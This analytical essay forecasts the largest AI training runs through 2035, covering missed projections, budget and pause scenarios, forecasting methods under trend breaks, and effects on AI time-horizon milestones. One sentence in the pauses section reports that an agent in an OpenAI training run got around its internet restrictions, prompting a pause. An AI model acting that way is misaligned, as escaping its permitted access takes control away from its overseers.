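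The team called the results projections and warned that they were unlikely to be good predictions, partly because Moore's law itself might break down.

### How the projection did

Grok 4 used about 10^26.7 FLOP in 2025, six times the forecasting model's median for that year and 3.6 times its upper bound of 10^26.14. The forecasting model, which was designed to include a slowdown, underestimated high growth that was already well underway.

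How badly the projection missed depends on which date "2025" means. If it means 1 January, the largest known run was still Gemini Ultra's, at 5×10^25 FLOP, which is slightly below the projected median. If the projection is extended to Grok 4's release in July, the median rises to about 1.5×10^26 FLOP and the upper bound to about 3×10^26. Grok 4 is still above that upper bound, but the error in Epoch's estimate of its compute could be larger than the gap.

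The projection was too low mainly because its fast growth rate was too low. The team had estimated that rate, a doubling every six months or 4× a year, from AI models of all kinds, but training compute for the largest language models was growing about 5× a year. Between the start of 2022 and July 2025, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.2.

The built-in slowdown contributed less. Because w starts to fall immediately, growth in the bearish scenario had dropped to 3.6× a year by 2025, five years before the reversion date, but this had lowered the total by less than 20%.

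The interval was also lopsided. Since w can't exceed 1, a reversion can only slow growth, and nothing else in the model speeds it up. For 2025, the upper bound was 1.7 times the median, while the median was almost four times the lower bound. The simulation also left out the scatter of individual runs around the trend, which matters a great deal when forecasting the largest run.

So the miss is a lesson about starting rates and narrow intervals, but it is almost no evidence about whether 2030 is a good guess for the reversion date. The projection has also since caught up with the largest known run, which was still Grok 4 in November 2026. By then the projection's median, interpolated between the published years, was between 4×10^26 and 8×10^26 FLOP. Growth of only 2.5× a year from Grok 4 would reach the model's median for 2030.

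### Causes that physical limits miss

The steady growth in training compute comes from developers' decisions about money. In the 2024 interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla told Filan he could only guess why growth had been so smooth. He suggested that developers scale up in steps because a very large run might fail, and each step teaches them how to do the next. He also suggested that they have a reason to wait, since better algorithms and chips will let them do more with the same money. If he is right, growth could slow as soon as developers decide that the next step isn't worth the money, even if plenty of chips and power are available.

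OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5. Transformer sets out the case that pre-training growth only paused, because OpenAI was short of chips and had found a method that needed less compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. Both causes are temporary, because more chips will arrive and the newer method can also be scaled up.

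A fall in investment would be more serious. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, names investment as the largest uncertainty in its forecast. A recession, a war or tight regulation could reduce it. So could disappointing progress, if investors decided that most of the profit would come from serving models close to the existing ones. Investment could also rise faster than the trend. Epoch cites a simplified economic model in which one sufficiently large training run can automate all work. In that model, optimal AI investment quickly reaches at least 10% of world output.

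Developers can also pause training on purpose. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then stopped that run and said it would pause other tool-use training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

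Such pauses barely affect a ten-year path if they stay short. The table shows how much smaller the largest run in 2035 would be after various interruptions. It assumes a path of 5× annual growth, with spending growing 3.5× a year, and no catching up after an interruption.

| Interruption | Size of the 2035 run, compared with no interruption |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in all frontier training | 94% |
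| Six-month pause in all frontier training | 45% |
| Budgets halve once, then grow as before | 50% |
| Budgets stay flat for three years | 2% |
| Budgets grow 1.7× a year instead of 3.5× from mid-2028 | 0.6% |

Even the first two rows probably overstate the effect of a pause. Chipmakers and data center builders keep working while a developer pauses, so its next run can start on a larger system. The record for training compute also depends on whichever developer is most willing to train, so a pause at OpenAI doesn't affect it if xAI or Google keeps training.

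A deliberate slowdown would therefore have to be coordinated or compulsory to change the path to 2035. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. A legal cap on the size of training runs could force a slowdown if it applied in every country able to exceed it. The compute thresholds in existing laws mostly trigger duties such as reporting and testing, and developers who meet those duties can exceed the thresholds.

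Slower budget growth is the most likely of these causes to change the ten-year path, because it can happen without an agreement among rivals and its effect compounds every year.

### What forecasters have published

*AI in 2030*, from Epoch AI, gives the most detailed case for continued growth. It argues that training compute will probably keep growing 4–5× a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10^29 FLOP. Epoch assumes that recent trends continue unless there is a clear reason they can't, and it found no such reason in data, chips or power. Orders for chips and data centers suggested that companies had already committed to enough spending for 2028, and AI revenue was growing fast enough to justify the investment.

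The growth rate and the run size in that forecast no longer match. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 4–5× a year would give a run of 5×10^29 to 1.6×10^30 FLOP by mid-2030, while a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 needs growth of only about 3× a year. Compute growth could therefore slow a lot and Epoch would still be right about the size of the run.

In May 2026, Epoch AI judged compute scaling "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", because the leading laboratories will run out of other companies' chips to absorb. This is compatible with the more optimistic outlook to 2030 on Epoch AI's dashboard if the slowdown comes around the end of the decade.

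The philosopher Toby Ord expected an earlier slowdown, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. That timing is plausible for compute, because the reinforcement-learning catch-up should be over by then. But the forecast would be hard to score, since "appreciable" could mean that growth falls to 4× a year or to 2×.

Even people who expect very rapid AI progress may expect compute to grow by less than 5× a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of fast AI takeoff, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25× a year until December 2027 and the leading company's share of it 1.5× a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4× a year. That now looks a little low, as OpenAI's compute grew about 4× in 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest models of 2026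 took about 1.3×10^27 FLOP to pre-train and that those of 2028 will take 2×10^28, which is growth of 3.9× a year. No developer has confirmed the 2026 figure.

At least one informal forecast was very accurate. Filan recalled a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote around 2021, imagining the next several years of AI, in which the best model of 2024 was trained on 5×10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra is the same. That estimate could be off by a factor of five, so the exact match is partly luck.

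Open forecasting questions should be a better source of odds, because many people answer the same precise question and someone scores the result, but those on training compute are now of limited use. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a crowd forecast of 81% in December 2025 for a 10^27 FLOP run by a U.S. developer before June 2027. The program has since closed and its site is a read-only archive, so nobody can update the forecast.

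The 81% depends on disclosure as well as compute, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules also require the developer or Epoch AI to publish a figure. The question could therefore resolve "no" simply because a developer kept its compute secret. The same forecasters gave a non-U.S. developer a 55% chance, which seems much too high. The base model for DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known Chinese models of 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, less than 1/300 of the threshold.

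Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) stopped taking forecasts in March 2025 and is due to resolve at the end of 2030. In October 2024, its median forecast for the last open date, apparently the end of 2030, was 71.9 million petaflop/s-days, or about 6×10^27 FLOP. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6×10^26 to 10^29. Grok 4 nearly reached the bottom of that range within nine months, so the forecasts were probably too low. A newer question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), covers the largest run by a series of years and stays open until 2123.

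Traders on a small play-money market were much more optimistic. In February 2026, they put a 65% chance on *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?*, which requires a cluster that is worth $1 trillion after depreciation and trains a single model. If a training run costs a tenth as much as the system it runs on, as Grok 4's did, such a cluster could train a model with about 9×10^29 FLOP, roughly 150 times the Metaculus median for about the same date.

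| Forecast | Largest run | Growth needed from Grok 4 | Odds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 | 1.4× a year | 81% |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 6×10^27 by the end of 2030 | 1.6× | 50% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 model | 5×10^28 in 2030 | 2.5× | 50% |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 10^29 in 2030 | 3× | "likely" |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* | 2×10^28 in 2028 | 3.4× | none |
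| *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?*, February 2026 | about 9×10^29 by the end of 2030 | 3.9× | 65% |

None of these run sizes requires 5× growth to continue from Grok 4. But few people made these forecasts. The play-money market seems to have had about two dozen traders. Another question, Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, had eight forecasters and a range from 4×10^28 to 10^39 FLOP, which is too wide to be useful.

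### Odds for the reversion date

A simpler version of the 2022 model, starting from Grok 4, can combine the evidence. In this version, compute grows 5× a year until the reversion date and 1.8× a year afterwards. The slower rate is roughly how fast purchases of computing power would grow if the hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew only as fast as their cash flow. The weights below are judgments, and each row is calculated for a date near the middle of its period.

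| End of 5× growth | Weight | Main reason | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 35% | Developers choose smaller runs, or growth has already slowed unseen | 1.4×10^30 |
| 2028–2030 | 50% | Money, power and the laboratories' share of chips all tighten | 1×10^31 |
| 2031–2034 | 14% | AI revenue lifts budgets far above today's | 4×10^32 |
| 2035 or later | 1% | The economy grows faster than it ever has | 5×10^33 |

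The first weight is about twice what Gott's rule gives for a trend that began in 2020, because the known record has stood since July 2025 and most published forecasts imply slower growth. The last weight is low because even an economy growing 30% a year couldn't pay for 5× growth lasting until 2035. Together the weights give a 15% chance that 5× growth continues past 2030, which is less than Epoch's statements suggest.

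The median reversion date is around the start of 2029, which puts the largest training run in 2035 at about 6×10^30 FLOP. Moving that date by a year changes the result by a factor of 2.8, but the growth rate after the break matters more. With the same reversion date, the largest run would reach 5×10^31 FLOP if compute grew 2.5× a year after the break, as chip sales have since 2024, and 2×10^30 FLOP if it grew 1.5× a year, close to what better chips alone would provide.

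## Forecasting while the trend is changing

The reversion-date weights put the median end of 5× growth around the start of 2029, but the break may already have happened. The known record for training compute has stood since July 2025, and chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, but a formal test needs years of data to confirm a slowdown. Until then, forecasters have to decide how much of the old trend to keep. Economists face the same choice after every recession and have tested several ways to adjust their forecasts. Each reduces the error if growth has changed but usually increases it if growth hasn't.

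### Why the misses keep the same sign

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, explain why some changes ruin a forecast while others do little harm. The harmful kind is a location shift, a change in the average value of the quantity the model forecasts. If the average moves from θ to θ*, a model fitted to the old data keeps forecasting θ, even if it described the past perfectly. Its average error is θ* − θ in every period until the forecaster changes the model. If the average stays the same and the model's other relationships change, the errors get larger but fall on both sides of zero.

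For training compute, the quantity to forecast is yearly growth in orders of magnitude, which is 0.70 when compute grows 5× a year and 0.40 when it grows 2.5×. If growth drops from 5× to 2.5×, a forecaster who adds 0.70 orders of magnitude to the newest run's compute each year will be too high by a factor of two every time. One who keeps extending the old trend line will be too high by a factor of two in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third.

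Official forecasts have this problem too. The Economics Observatory cites the British government's five-year productivity forecasts as an example of recurring errors. Many economic models make the problem worse because they contain a term that pulls each forecast back towards the old average.

A written record of past forecasts makes the problem easy to spot. If forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, four misses in a row will all be too high or all too low one time in eight, and six in a row one time in 32. This check doesn't require an estimate of when the trend broke, but the forecasts have to be dated and the training runs have to be public.

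### Which years to fit

The obvious remedy is to discard everything from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this often discards too much. Old data bias the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also average out noise. For a simple average of yearly growth rates, the expected squared error of the estimate is

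(change in growth × share of the window from before the break)² + K² ÷ years in the window

where K is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The first term grows as the window reaches further back, and the second shrinks. Old data are most useful when the break is small, when few years have passed since it, and when growth was steadier before the break than after.

The table applies this to a fall in growth from 5× to 2.5× a year, with K at 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two). The entries are typical errors in the estimated growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year. Scatter of a factor of two is plausible for the largest run, since the known record rose 2.5-fold in the year to July 2024 and tenfold in the year after.

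| Years since the break | Only those years | One earlier year added | Six earlier years added | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

One year after the break, even a window that includes six years of data from before it gives a better forecast than the single year since. Four years after the break, including the older data makes the forecast worse.

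Nobody knows the break date when the forecast has to be made. The last column uses a method that doesn't need it, from *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010). The method fits the same model to the last two years, the last three, and so on up to the whole series, then averages the forecasts. Recent years get the most weight because they appear in every window. In this example, the average does about as well as the best single window.

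Averaging over windows loses little accuracy when the trend hasn't broken. With eight years of data and no break, its error is 0.13, compared with 0.11 for fitting the whole series and 0.21 for fitting only the last two years. Pesaran and Pick also compared averaging with a method that first estimates the break date and then uses only later data. Averaging did better for small and medium breaks. Estimating the date did better when the change in growth was as large as the yearly scatter, which is about the size of a fall from 5× to 2.5×. However, their simulated series had 100 observations, and a forecaster of training compute has six or seven.

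### Correcting for the latest miss

A quicker remedy is to adjust the next forecast by the latest error, which economists call intercept correction. If the last forecast was two points too high, the forecaster lowers the next one by two points.

Castle and colleagues tried the correction on British data from the years around the 2008 recession. A simple model fitted to GDP growth from 1958 to 2007 overestimated annual growth by an average of 1.1 percentage points over the next 14 quarters. The correction reduced that bias to 0.1 points and the typical error from 1.65 to 0.98. But for unemployment over 2009–2014, it increased the typical error of one standard model from 0.90 to 1.10. Average unemployment hadn't shifted, because the rate rose to only 8% after a 6% fall in output.

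The 2035 forecast already makes a mild correction of this kind by starting from Grok 4's own compute instead of from a line fitted through earlier models. This corrects the level but not the growth rate. Correcting the growth rate after a single miss is far riskier, because one bad data point looks exactly like a break in the trend, and only a break justifies changing the rate. If Epoch's estimate for the newest run were too low by a factor of three, and a forecaster took the shortfall as a lasting threefold drop in the yearly growth factor, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, after ten years.

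### Damping the trend

The remedies so far all estimate current growth and then extend it. Damping instead lets growth fade with distance. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, multiply each further period's growth by a constant φ between 0 and 1. Applied to the logarithm of compute, the forecast h years ahead is

log(compute now) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × yearly growth

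With φ at 0.9, the bracket adds up to 5.86 over ten years instead of 10. Multiplying by 0.70 gives 4.1 orders of magnitude of growth, so the largest run in 2035 would use 10^(26.7 + 4.1), or about 6×10^30 FLOP. Growth would be 4.3× in the first year, 2.6× in the fifth and 1.8× in the tenth. Total growth cannot exceed 6.3 orders of magnitude, however far the forecast runs.

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series from an earlier forecasting competition. They held back the end of each series, forecast it, and compared the average percentage errors.

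| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Undamped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 (monthly series only) | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 (monthly series only) | 21.7% | 24.8% |

Undamped trends tended to overshoot at long range, but damping helped mostly with quarterly and monthly data. In a subsample of 111 series, the yearly ones mostly had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and forecast accuracy for the yearly series hardly changed. A rival method that damped every series had low median errors but a few enormous errors, because its forecasts fell far behind the trends that continued. Twenty-four years later, *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) repeated the fitting on 3,003 series from a newer competition. The procedure applied some damping to 70% or 84% of all the series, and to 57% or 71% of the yearly ones,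 depending on how it set the starting values.

The later paper also interprets φ as a probability. Suppose a trend has a fixed chance φ of continuing each period, and growth stops when the trend ends. The average of all the possible paths, in logarithms, is then exactly the damped curve. A φ of 0.9 therefore means a 10% chance each year that growth ends, close to the 14% that Gott's rule gives for the coming year. The curve is smooth because it averages over sudden stops at unknown dates, so the actual path need not look like it.

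Training compute has too short a history to estimate φ, and the forecast depends heavily on its value. The 2035 run would use about 1×10^32 FLOP if φ is 0.95, but 1.6×10^29 if it is 0.8. The competitions are of little help this far ahead because they tested forecasts of yearly series only up to six years out.

### How wide an honest interval is

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how fast forecast errors should grow as the forecast horizon lengthens. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the effects of the shocks are permanent. The same model can describe the logarithm of training compute.

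The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The error has two parts:

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of τ future shocks

The future shocks have a variance of τK². The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Added together,

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term overtakes the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. For ten years ahead and six yearly changes, about what the current trend offers since 2020,

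τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/6 ≈ 26.7

Most of that comes from not knowing the growth rate. With K at 0.3, the standard error is 0.3 × √26.7 ≈ 1.55 orders of magnitude. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same six changes, so the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With five degrees of freedom, a 90% interval extends 2.0 standard errors, or 3.1 orders of magnitude, on either side of the forecast. For the straight-line forecast for 2035, that gives a range from 4×10^30 to 7×10^36 FLOP.

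This interval is probably still too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies from past data. Errors grew as predicted for forecasts further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Their correction for this widens the compute interval to about 4.1 orders of magnitude either way, although the corrected formula is only approximate with so few data. The interval also depends on K. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and extending that relationship to 5× a year gives a K of 0.31 on one fitted curve and 0.54 on another. Both are long extrapolations, since DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, improved 2.3× a year.

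A longer history of 16 yearly changes at a steady rate would narrow the basic interval to 2.1 orders of magnitude either way. Across the 53 technologies, forecasts from 16-year windows, the longest that Farmer and Lafond report, were more accurate than those from short windows, which is a reason not to discard old data too readily. But frontier compute has no 16-year stretch of steady growth to use, because its growth slowed around 2018.

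All of this assumes that the drift stays the same. Some of the 53 technologies had breaks in their trends, so the corrected interval allows for surprises of the usual size, but it doesn't account for limits that a forecaster already knows about. For example, a run at the top of the basic range would cost more than 1,000 times what the world now produces in a year. The formula gives a sensible width for uncertainty about a steady trend, but the center of the forecast has to come from other evidence.

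### Three paths to 2035

The table shows three paths from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. The first keeps growing 5× a year. The second damps that growth by a factor of 0.9 each year. The third grows 5× a year for four years and then 1.4× a year, roughly the growth from better chips alone.

| Date | Straight line | Damped trend | Break in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 1.3×10^28 | 8×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 |
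| Mid-2029 | 3×10^29 | 7×10^28 | 3×10^29 |
| Mid-2031 | 8×10^30 | 4×10^29 | 6×10^29 |
| Mid-2033 | 2×10^32 | 2×10^30 | 1.2×10^30 |
| Mid-2035 | 5×10^33 | 6×10^30 | 2×10^30 |

The damped path and the break end within a factor of three of each other, although the first slows from the start and the second doesn't slow until 2029. In mid-2027 all three paths are within a factor of two of each other, which is less than the error in a typical estimate of a closed model's compute. The size of the largest run will therefore provide very little evidence about 2035 for several years.

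The weights for combining the paths are judgments. The straight line gets 1%, the same probability the reversion-date model gave to 5× growth lasting until 2035. The damped trend gets 60% because it averages over many end dates, and the break gets 39% because it assumes a single date and flat spending afterwards. The scatter around each path comes only from the future-shock term, 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 orders of magnitude, because the choice among paths already covers part of the uncertainty about growth.

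| Summary of the combined forecast | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Median | 4×10^30 |
| 90% range | 1×10^29 to 2×10^32 |
| Mean of the three central values | 5×10^31 |
| Mean with scatter included | 6×10^32 |

The median, which the largest run is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, depends little on the straight line. Raising the straight line's weight from 1% to 5%, at the expense of the damped trend, moves the median only from 4.4×10^30 to 4.9×10^30 FLOP. The same change would raise the mean of the central values almost fivefold, because the straight line already supplies 91% of that mean at a weight of 1%. Adding scatter raises the mean another elevenfold, to a level above about 98% of the outcomes in the forecast. A mean would suit someone whose costs rise in proportion to FLOP, but this one mostly reflects how much probability the forecaster gave to the straight line,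 a path that nobody could pay for.

The range is more useful for planning, and its ends can be checked against the physical limits. The low end, 1×10^29 FLOP, is less than twice what Meta's Hyperion site could do in an 8.6-month run from early 2028, so it would mean that the largest run almost stops growing after the sites now under construction are built. The high end is already generous, since it would take about 500 gigawatts.

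All three paths assume that growth was still 5× a year when Grok 4 came out. If the true rate had already fallen to 2.5×, the damped trend would reach only 1×10^29 FLOP by 2035, the bottom of the range. Agreement between methods that use the same history is weak evidence that they are right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend costs over time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and found that when one overshot, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

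Combining forecasts protects against choosing the worst model, but it isn't a way to get the best forecast. In the two British tests by Castle and colleagues, the average of all the models never came first or second. For GDP, though, its typical error was 1.16, well below the simple model's 1.65.

### Which indicators move first

Castle and colleagues doubt that anyone can forecast a break from the series alone. Forecasters also need separate, timely information about what drives the break and a model that can use it. Such information is unusually easy to get for training compute because companies must commit money, chips and buildings before a run can start.

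Chip sales lead finished training runs by about 6 to 15 months, because chips take three to six months to enter service after a sale and a frontier run takes roughly three to nine months. Spending guidance issued in January covers purchases through the year, so it adds another six months of lead time on average. Construction is the earliest signal. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build, so a finished run comes two and a half to three years after construction starts.

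| Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Lead over a finished run | Suggests an earlier break | Suggests a later break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× a year | 6–15 months | Below 2× for four quarters | Above 3.3× for four quarters |
| Capital expenditure guidance, four hyperscalers | $720–740 billion for 2026 | 1–2 years | Below $900 billion for 2027 | Above $1.24 trillion for 2027 |
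| Largest planned site | 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 | 2½–3 years | Delay beyond mid-2028 | A site of 5.3 million by the same date |

The thresholds come from trends that the forecast already uses. Spending of $900 billion in 2027 would mean growth of about 23%, the rate at which the hyperscalers' operating cash flow is growing, and $1.24 trillion would continue the recent 70% growth in spending. A site of 5.3 million H100-equivalents would put the record back on its fitted line.

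Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined guidance for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft caused the drop by cutting $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A late delivery pushes some compute into the next year but isn't evidence of weaker demand, so a forecaster should check why guidance changed before interpreting the change.

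Financing looks weaker. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet's cash burn reached $9.07 billion in the quarter, up from $5.9 billion in the previous quarter, its first negative one in 22 years as a public company. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's $18.6 billion offset less than half of that. If the secondhand figures are right, the four companies' combined spending overtook their cash flow that quarter, as Epoch AI projected in June.

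Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day as investors reacted, and growth is slowing in the advertising and retail businesses that fund the buildout (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). Yet none of the four made a large cut, and Alphabet's finance chief said that capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027. Share prices can fall sharply without affecting chip orders, so guidance for 2027 is a better test.

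When readings cross the thresholds, the forecaster should adjust the date of the break more than the weights. Moving 20 points of weight from the damped trend to the 2029 break lowers the 2035 median only from 4.4×10^30 to 3.6×10^30 FLOP, because the two paths end close together. Moving the break by one year changes that path's endpoint by a factor of 3.6 (5 ÷ 1.4). If all three indicators pointed to an early break, a forecaster might move it to mid-2027 and raise its weight to 60%, which would cut the median to about 7×10^29. Three high readings might justify a break in mid-2031 with the same weight, which would raise the median to about 2×10^31.

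### One quiet quarter

Quarterly figures are noisy enough to mislead anyone who revises after each one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that growth in chip sales has slowed from 2.5× to 1.5× a year, and that quarterly sales usually land within about 20% of the trend. Then a quarter with no growth at all is 1.9 times as likely if growth has slowed as if it hasn't. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by that ratio, gives

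0.25 × 1.86 ≈ 0.47, or a probability of 32%

That is a real change, but the slowdown is still less likely than not. Four flat quarters in a row would raise the probability to 75%. If the second quarter made up the whole shortfall, the probability would fall to 13%, below where it started. The calculation treats quarters as independent, but they aren't around a change of chip generation, because buyers delay orders for several months at a time. Two flat quarters then provide little more evidence of a slowdown than one.

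The four hyperscalers had spent over $515 billion by the end of September 2026, which leaves roughly $205–225 billion of their guidance for the fourth quarter. Fourth-quarter spending about level with the third quarter's is therefore predictable and wouldn't be news. Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. This newer figure doesn't support the hint of a further slowdown in chip sales during the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

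Three habits prevent most overreactions. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes some of the unevenness. Writing down thresholds in advance stops a forecaster from choosing them to fit the latest headline. Setting a fixed date for revisions, such as February, when companies have given guidance for the new year, limits how often a forecaster is tempted to revise. There is still good reason to revise at once when an event directly changes what developers can build, such as a binding cap on training runs or the cancellation of a major site.

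### When a trend only seems to have ended

A forecaster who has just missed a slowdown is tempted to see the next one too early. For example, the price-performance of AI chips was nearly flat from 2023 through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI. An analyst in the summer of 2024 would have had more than a year of data suggesting that the trend of cheaper computing had stalled, but improvement averaged 49% a year over the whole period.

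The computing power of the largest data center moved in the same way. In Epoch AI's records, it stayed at 100,000 H100-equivalents from September 2024 to February 2025, then doubled in one step. A departure from the trend can last much longer, as it did for the cost of solar modules. Farmer and Lafond note that this cost strayed far from its trend line in the early 2000s, yet fell by an average of about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013.

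Forecasting the end of the trend too early can produce as large an error as forecasting it too late. A forecaster who switches to 1.4× growth a year while compute keeps growing 5× a year will be too low by a factor of 46 after three years. One who stays at 5× after growth has dropped to 1.4× will be too high by the same factor. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is wrong by a factor of about 7 in either case, so it is the better starting point while a forecaster can't yet tell which case applies. Forecasters should then revise upward as quickly as downward. If total chip sales return to growth of 3.3× a year once Rubin takes over, a forecaster who lowered their growth estimate during the lull should raise it again.

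## Carrying a compute slowdown into forecasts of AI capability

Many forecasts of AI capability extend a past trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months. Training compute grew just as steadily over those years. If growing compute helped to lengthen time horizons, a compute slowdown will make later milestones arrive after the dates forecast by extending the trend.

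### A rule that ties the two trends together

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate how much later. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling that efficiency has the same effect as doubling the compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, and the model assumes that compute is the only thing that limits how many experiments a developer can do. In the long run this gives

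growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

with all growth rates in logarithms. Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the eventual percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, the equation simplifies to

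growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in R&D compute

As long as γ and r stay constant, halving compute growth also halves time-horizon growth. For doubling times, the rule becomes

new doubling time = old doubling time × log(old growth factor) ÷ log(new growth factor)

Suppose time horizons double every four months. That is close to the recent pace, which Globaia, a site that charts AI data, puts at 129 days since 2023. If compute growth then falls from 4× to 2× a year,

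4 × log 4 ÷ log 2 = 8 months

Time horizons would then grow 2.8-fold a year instead of eightfold, doubling about every 8 months instead of every 4. If annual growth in training compute fell from 5× to 1.8×, the slowdown assumed in the reversion-date odds, the doubling time would lengthen to 11 months.

### How long the delays are

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI. They estimated the company's R&D compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed compute keeps getting cheaper at the historical rate and growth after 2030 continues at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

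Whitfill and colleagues found that AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the same milestone slipped by seven years, while week-long tasks at 50% slipped by only two. The pattern follows from

delay = doublings still needed when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

A model's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon, so the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach the same milestone, and more of those doublings fall in the slow period. Milestones at longer task lengths are delayed more for the same reason.

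The paper presents the scenario as mainly illustrative, and its dates are outdated because they rely on a seven-month doubling time, while time horizons have since grown faster. Globaia's chart of METR's data shows a time horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The table starts from 17 hours and assumes that the doubling time rises from four months to eight at the start of 2028. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000, and assumes the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

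| Milestone | Four-month doubling throughout | Eight-month doubling from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | May 2027 | May 2027 | none |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | February 2028 | April 2028 | 2 months |
| One-year tasks, 50% reliability | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| One-year tasks, 80% reliability | May 2029 | September 2030 | 16 months |

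If time horizons keep growing at the recent pace, a compute slowdown in 2028 comes too late to have much effect on when AI can do month-long tasks. It matters more for when AI can do very long tasks or reach high reliability, or if the recent pace doesn't last.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open model families from Meta and Alibaba. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they corrected for how much data each model had used.

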